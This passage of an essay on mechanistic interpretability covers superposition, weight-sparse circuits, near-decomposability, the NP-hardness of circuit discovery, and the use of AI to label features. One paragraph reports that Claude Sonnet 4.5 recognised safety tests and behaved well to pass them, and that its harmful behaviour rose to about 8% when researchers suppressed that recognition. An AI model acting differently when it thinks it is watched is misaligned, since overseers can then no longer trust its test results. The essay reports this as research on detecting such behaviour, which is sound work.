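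Telling such passages from random text is fairly easy. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a unit's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the unit off as the best such replacement could. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

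This is good evidence that units in large modern models are better chunks than most researchers believed, at least when they are strongly active. It doesn't refute superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small networks. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units have several unrelated meanings. But superposition may be a smaller obstacle to understanding large models than it seemed in 2022.

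People can sometimes use such descriptions to repair a model. In 2024, language models often ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. If Anyone Builds It reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that some of the most active units in one such model related to dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In dates and verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model answered correctly.

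Describing each unit would still not explain how the units work together. Nanda gives the example of a unit for pointed objects that might contribute to something quite different whenever a unit for socks is also active. At ten minutes per unit, a person would need more than 25 working years just to study GPT-2 XL's units individually.

### What a model can put into words

Other work in 2026 looked for the parts of a model's activity that are easiest to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July, describes a small set of patterns that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. The researchers found them by measuring how each pattern of activity affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Most of the processing lies outside this set, so someone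 who could read the whole set would still miss most of the computation.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which also gives a readable but incomplete account of how they reach the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning.

The DISCOVER method finds where a model's activity holds a particular item in a particular role. In one test, researchers gave a model the sum −2 + 3 × −4 and replaced the internal pattern for the 3 with the pattern for an 8. The model then answered −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4, instead of −14. Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort* reports that 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, changed its answers as expected 90.3%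 of the time on average. The tasks were all well defined, so the researchers knew which items and roles to look for.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have fewer connections from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. A parameter of zero means no connection, so each unit could affect only a few others.

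The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than its equivalent in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. Two units in an early layer respond to the opening mark, one by detecting a quotation mark and the other by distinguishing single from double. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the circuits for harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type.

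Removing connections from a network of a given size makes its predictions worse. Larger networks can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also hadn't found a way to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Mead and Conway's rules for chip designers gave up some efficiency for simplicity too, but the loss was small enough for the industry to accept.

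### Are neural networks nearly decomposable?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues tested networks for something close to Simon's near-decomposability. They used an algorithm to divide each network's units into groups with as little connection between them as possible. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same parameters in shuffled positions. So training tends to produce some grouping, but a network can be more grouped than chance and still be far from nearly decomposable.

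Groups of connections need not match tasks people would recognise. Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for such a match in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021) by finding which parameters a network needs for each task. Networks tended to use different parameters for different operations, which is encouraging, but they also tended to use different parameters for the same operation when it applied to different inputs. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it twice, so readers would have to study it only once. Quanta Magazine likewise reports that language models can contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and that they sometimes use different procedures for variations of one task.

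The patterns of activity in a network may be more orderly than its connections. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of chunking from psychology and looked for patterns of activity across many units that recur as a network processes text. They found patterns that matched words, phrases and more abstract ideas. When they imposed one of these patterns on a language model, the model's output shifted towards the corresponding idea. This is evidence of recognisable parts, though it doesn't show that the parts interact only weakly.

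The clearest evidence of dense interaction comes from circuit tracing. Because every layer shares the same running list of numbers, the replacement model's features are all connected to some degree. Thirty million features make about 450 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues examined the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model more likely to name a game, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. Some strong connections, which the researchers call interference, have no effect in practice because they join features that are never active together.

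On a single prompt, most of these connections don't matter. About 235 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt involves around 2,350 features and fewer than three million pairs. Tests on single prompts also show some separation between parts. For example, reversing the 6 in 36 + 59 left the model's estimate of the answer's size mostly unchanged.

To understand the model in general, people would need to know which connections matter across all prompts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central issue for this work and say they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid it. The general approach has succeeded on narrow subjects. For example, most of the connections made sense among the 2,931 features that the smaller research model uses most for two-digit addition.

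Researchers can filter out interference by ignoring connections between features that are rarely active together, but this also discards connections through which one feature consistently switches another off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. If the suppression always works, the two are never active together and the connection looks like interference, even though it helps determine whether the model responds that it can't answer a question about a person or gives a made-up answer.

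Researchers usually test what part of a network does by switching it off and seeing what changes. This test can be misleading. Quanta Magazine describes "emergent self-repair", in which other components change their behaviour to compensate for the missing part. A researcher who saw no change in the output might then wrongly conclude that the part had been doing nothing.

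## Whether the same limit applies to neural networks

A person who wants to understand a large neural network needs a description that is both accurate and short enough to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can have both. A fuller version of their argument, starting from the limits of working memory, has five steps:

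1. A person can relate only about four independent chunks at once.
2. So a person can understand a larger system only through chunks whose insides they can ignore.
3. This works only if the system, or a good approximation of it, is nearly decomposable.
4. A large trained network has no description of this kind that is short enough for a person to learn.
5. So no person can understand a large trained network.

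The exact number in step 1 matters little, because someone who could relate eight chunks instead of four would still fall far short of the roughly 2,350 features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a ten-token prompt. The other steps are easier to dispute.

### Working through a network on paper

Anyone who can multiply and add can calculate a network's output with a pencil, without chunking anything. The small network that adds whole numbers by treating them as points on a circle has 227,000 parameters. Using each one once, at ten seconds per multiplication, would take about 79 eight-hour days. The person would then know the answer to one sum, but not that the network used a circle to find it.

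Working on paper lets people get around the limit on calculating. It doesn't remove the limit on understanding, but it helps, because people can write down an intermediate result, name it and then treat it as a unit. The researchers who explained the circle network noticed waves in its parameters and knew the formula for the cosine of a sum, so they could replace thousands of multiplications with a few meaningful steps. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that people usually miss the main lesson of a celebrated result in this field, that only people who knew the right mathematics could understand how the network worked.

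This supports step 2, since the people who succeeded did so by finding better chunks. But it also means the limit isn't fixed. A network that nobody can follow today may become readable once someone invents the right mathematics.

### Gases and other systems without separate parts

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, which collide constantly and don't form nearly independent groups. Physicists can still predict its pressure with a short law,

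pV = nRT,

which relates the pressure p, the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T. (R is a constant.) That makes four variables, about as many as a person can relate at once. Step 3 is therefore false as a general rule, because people can understand some systems through laws about the whole.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing for AI Frontiers, recommend that AI researchers start from patterns of activity across many units, an approach called representation engineering, instead of from individual units. Meteorologists likewise don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. To support the approach, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers.

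The gas law works because the molecules are interchangeable and the pressure depends only on their average behaviour. A network's parameters are not interchangeable, and shuffling a language model's parameters would make it produce nonsense. Researchers have laws that predict how the average error of language models falls as the models and their training data grow, but not whether a particular model can name the capital of Texas. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts or why some of their abilities appear abruptly.

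A network may also be less tangled than it looks. Suppose a device measures temperature t and humidity h, but stores t + h and t − h. A change in either measurement alters both stored numbers, so neither number alone reveals the temperature or the humidity. But half their sum is the temperature and half their difference is the humidity, so the device is decomposable once someone finds the right way to describe it.

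In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a systematic search for such descriptions. They restructure a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, and choose the most concise description that is still accurate enough. In one example, a model has one mechanism for identifying an animal and another for identifying its colour. The two look entangled in the model's original layout but separate in the new one. They warn that researchers who divide a model in the wrong places may describe every part perfectly and still fail to explain the whole.

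Researchers have found dense connections between the features of language models, but they could still find a different set of parts with fewer connections. Step 3 is easier to defend if it is weakened to the claim that people can understand a large system only if they can describe it as nearly independent parts or have a law about the whole that answers their question.

### Three reasons to lack a short explanation

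Step 4 is the most important, and people defend it with three kinds of argument. The network may have no short description, it may have one that nobody can find, or it may have one that people can find but not follow.

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No short description exists | A directory of a million unrelated telephone numbers | Accepting less detail |
| Finding it takes too much computation | A million digits that a cipher generated from a short secret key | Better search methods, or a hint about the key |
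| People can't follow it | A one-line rule in which ten variables all interact | Better notation, training or a larger working memory |

Only the last obstacle is a limit of the human mind. A being with unlimited working memory still couldn't shorten the directory.

### How far people could compress a network

The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They add that if someone did, it might mean the model could be vastly smaller.

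A paragraph is a very strict standard, though, because people can learn far more than they can hold in mind at once. A 500-page book contains about a megabyte of text, so someone who read one a week for 50 years would read about 2.5 gigabytes. Researchers would have to compress a one-terabyte model about 400-fold to produce a description that one person could read in a working life, compared with a billion-fold for a one-kilobyte paragraph. Even 400-fold is optimistic, because understanding a description is harder than reading it.

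One argument that such compression is impossible relies on counting. There are 2^n possible programs n bits long but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions at least 11 bits shorter, so fewer than one program in 1,000 can be shortened by even 11 bits. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) notes that most large programs therefore can't be reduced to a much smaller algorithm, and calls this particularly relevant to large neural networks.

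But the count covers every possible program, and nearly all of those do nothing useful. What holds for most programs need not hold for trained networks, because training selects networks that do something useful. A short formula largely explains at least one of them, the circle network.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) avoids this objection by considering only models that perform well. Suppose a model receives a question X and gives probability q(Y|X) to the correct answer Y. A completely faithful explanation would let people calculate all the model's probabilities as precisely as they liked. They could then use a code that gives likelier answers shorter codewords, so that Y takes about log₂(1/q(Y|X)) bits.

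The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the answer. Their combined length therefore can't be less than C(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. On average, and ignoring small terms,

length of explanation + log₂(1/q(Y|X)) ≥ C(Y|X).

If the model predicts well, the middle term is small. If the answers are also complex, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful.

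This limit is weak for a single question. People can always describe an answer by writing it out, so the formula never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. Suppose a model stores random seven-digit telephone numbers for a million people. If someone asks for one number, the formula requires an explanation of only about seven digits, but if they ask for all of them, it requires about seven million, because the explanation has to contain the whole directory.

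But a model that stored names and numbers in a simple list would be easy to understand. It looks up a name and returns the number beside it, and people can understand this without memorising the list. The proof applies equally to this model and to one with a million unrelated procedures, which might be impossible to understand. Language models store a great many separate facts, so a complete explanation of a language model would surely be long. How hard the model would be to understand depends more on how many different procedures it uses, which nobody has counted.

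Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers explain only the behaviour that matters for a particular use, and that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about what such explanations leave out. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases in which a model is dangerous.

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does, because such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems were much weaker than language models. Expert systems were programs built, mostly in the 1980s, from if-then rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists.

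Expert systems were weak partly because people had to think of all the rules. Rules extracted from a trained neural network could be millions of times more numerous. The failures of expert systems in the 1980s don't show that such a list is impossible, but they are better evidence that it would be too long to read.

A related argument uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* explains that for some systems, even someone with perfect information can't predict the result without doing as much computation as the system. This may well be true of large networks, but it mainly limits prediction, since someone who understands long division still has to do the division to get the answer. Wolfram also expects there will often be no human-level explanation of why a network works. The circle network is a very small counterexample.

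### How hard it is to find a circuit

Many people expected neural networks to be much easier to explain than brains, because researchers can read every parameter and alter any unit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) tested this expectation mathematically in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*.

A sufficient circuit is a set of units that, on its own, produces the same output as the whole network. The researcher has to find out whether one exists with no more than a given number of units. Checking every possible set is infeasible, since 20 units can be chosen from 1,000 in about 3 × 10^41 ways.

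Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A method is fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any of these problems, but nobody has proved it.

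One of these problems is to find a group of people who all know each other, given who knows whom. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any case of this problem into a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exactly when there is a group of k people who all know each other. For a group of four, the circuit has six units for the pairs, four for the people and the two extra units, or 12 in all. A method that found small circuits quickly could therefore also find these groups quickly.

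*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions about networks of simple layered units, which language models also contain. The table shows some of the results.

| What a researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Units that respond to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other inputs | Easy |
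| A circuit that works for one input, with one unit known to be essential | Easy |
| The smallest circuit that works for one input | NP-hard |
| The smallest set of units whose removal changes one output | NP-hard |
| The smallest circuit that works for every input | NP-hard, and probably harder still |

The hard problems remain hard even when the network is shallow. Under widely held assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest size.

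Researchers who solve the easy circuit problem give up the guarantee that every unit in the circuit is needed. Suppose a million units are removed one at a time, in any order. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, removing a unit must break it at some point. A researcher can find such a point in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that point works and needs the next unit to be removed, but it may include thousands of other units that do nothing.

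Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic methods often solve this easier problem when researchers want the harder one solved. This would explain why the circuits these methods find are sometimes larger than necessary or fail on new inputs. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it once. Checking it on every combination of 100 on-off inputs would take more than 10^30 runs, unless someone found a shortcut.

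Even a circuit with no unnecessary parts can give a misleading explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six units. The output is 1 when an odd number of units are 1.

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

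Units 2 and 3 cancel out, as do units 4 and 5, so the network copies its second input. Unit 1 can do this alone. Units 2 and 4 can also do it together, but neither can do it alone. A researcher who found that pair would have a faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts, but would think that the network combines both inputs, having discarded unit 1 and the simpler explanation it provides.

All the hardness results concern the worst case, meaning that no fast method works for every possible network, including the peculiar ones that Adolfi and colleagues built from lists of acquaintances. Training may never produce a network like that. Finding the smallest equivalent of an ordinary logic circuit is also a hard problem, but chip designers use software that usually gives a good enough answer. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the one-input problems into a standard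 logic problem, which existing programs handle well in practice.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a convenient structure, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of these circuits are unfaithful.

In somewhat encouraging work, Hadad and colleagues used verification software to find circuits in standard image-recognition networks and to prove that each circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input within a small range. Circuits that other methods had found by testing samples could stop matching the network after a minute change to the input. These networks are far smaller than language models, and it is unclear how much larger a network the method can handle.

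In theory, searching for concepts is easy but searching for the smallest circuits is hard, which may partly explain why researchers have found tens of millions of features but convincing circuits for only a few behaviours. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional, has suggested a further problem, that most features may be too rare for researchers to detect, like the dark matter that astronomers can't observe directly.

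### Concepts that people may lack

Even a short, accurate description of a neural network might rely on concepts that nobody can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call these "alien concepts" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* and distinguish them from merely unfamiliar concepts, which people could learn with effort or a good translation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much "explanatory optimism". Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how such a network behaves, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they have no argument for the conjecture, but they say that research on the inner workings of networks can't succeed unless the weak form is true.

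The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some level can likewise understand whatever another such mind understands, given enough time, good explanations and tools for storing information.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. A person with a pencil can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, but can follow every step of the circle network for 79 days without learning how it adds. "Enough time" could also mean thousands of years. A more useful version of the conjecture would be that people can understand most of a network's behaviour within a working life. To test this, researchers would first have to decide what counts as "most".

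Researchers can already test whether people can understand a neural network's individual concepts by trying to teach them. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that the chess program AlphaZero used but that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then did better on new positions. With only four players, practice or luck could account for some of the improvement, and the players may have chosen better moves without being able to explain them. But the result suggests that at least some unfamiliar concepts aren't beyond human understanding.

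John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for such concepts. They taught a language model a new word for the length of a reply, which people could use to control how long its replies were. Length is an easy concept, so this shows only that people and a model can use a new word to refer to the same thing. The experiment with invented rules about aliens is a reason for caution, because people took longer to use explanations containing new names.

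Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that scientists will learn from neural networks. AI can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that give biologists little insight, and he thinks that studying how the networks make these predictions could help people understand the patterns. If so, understanding part of a network would be valuable even if the rest stayed obscure.

### Understanding enough for a purpose

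Even if the earlier steps were sound, step 5 would follow only for complete understanding, which people seldom need. No one understands the whole of Linux, but its developers can repair it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from their field that people only ever interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". The right precision depends on what the person wants to do.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar view at the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering. It thinks interpretability's useful results so far have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explained the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

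The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there tested the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour on their existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. They found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. They identified a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of harmful behaviour then rose to about 8%.

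The researchers needed only one pattern to show that the original result was wrong, and didn't have to know how the model recognised a test. The true rate may not be 8%, though, because subtracting the pattern may have changed other things about the model.

The team changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, and felt it had learned little about whether the features were useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the researchers had expected a detector built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that it mostly didn't. They now try to choose a task with a measurable result before they start, though they don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time.

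This satisfied neither side completely. In a comment under the post, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He and Hiscott had already argued for spending less on this kind of research, citing a months-long study of one circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The units the researchers found became worse at their task when the format of the question changed slightly. Another commenter worried that researchers who pursue only useful results may miss the most important ones, since Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before he worked it out.

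Some researchers still had more ambitious aims in 2026. Gauderis, Ayonrinde and colleagues want to explain a model as completely as possible, and they treat finding the explanation as a search that computers could largely automate. Cammarata's claim that most units have one main job is even more optimistic.

Partial understanding is enough for some purposes but not others. To find out why a model gave a wrong answer, researchers may need only one cause, and they can confirm it by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. To show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive people, they would have to account for everything that could produce one. If they didn't understand 10% of the model, the tendency could be in that part. Step 5 is too strong for questions about why a model made an error, but it may well be right for questions about whether a model has a hidden tendency.

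### AI as the interpreter

Researchers found 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One person spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,500 working years to label them all, so researchers use AI to do it.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each unit in GPT-2 XL, based on passages that strongly activated the unit. Then they gave GPT-4 only the description and had it predict the unit's activity on other text. They scored each description by how well the predictions matched the unit's actual activity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. Jing Huang and colleagues later examined the highest-scoring descriptions and found that even those were often wrong.

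The methods and models have improved a great deal since then. Tigges and colleagues tested AI-written descriptions of units in a much newer model. The descriptions scored 95% when used to recognise passages that activate a unit, and 73% of the best possible score when used in place of the unit's strong activity. A description can therefore be good enough to identify the passages that activate a unit without capturing exactly what the unit does.

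An agent can also run experiments, such as writing new text to see whether a unit responds. To measure how well this works, in 2023 Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues tested agents on functions they had built, so they already knew how each one worked. The agents could often describe a function's general behaviour but tended to miss details that applied to only some inputs. Current models would probably do much better than the 2023 models those agents used. But Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short explanations to miss unusual cases, so these are worth testing separately.

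Yogesh warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that an AI describing a model's activity in words can make up thoughts the model never had. Cheng adds that if people need a larger AI to explain a smaller one, they will also need something to explain the larger AI.

People can avoid that regress if they can test what the AI tells them. Mathematicians don't need to understand how Claude came up with a proof, because a small program checks every step. Nothing as conclusive exists for labels, but people can check a sample. If someone picked 300 of the 30 million labels at random and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong, which could still be nearly 300,000 labels.

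People can check a sample of the labels to estimate how far to trust the rest, but this doesn't help them understand the features they haven't looked at. For those, they rely on the AI's word, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on their colleagues. They can understand any single explanation better by using it to make predictions. If an AI reports that a model answered "Austin" because it had identified the state as Texas, a person can predict what will happen if they replace Texas with California, then try it. Someone whose predictions keep coming true for new cases understands that part of the model, even though an AI found the explanation.

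People would still depend on the AI to choose what to show them. If it left out the model's shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, a person could test the path through Texas, find that it worked, and never learn about the shortcut.
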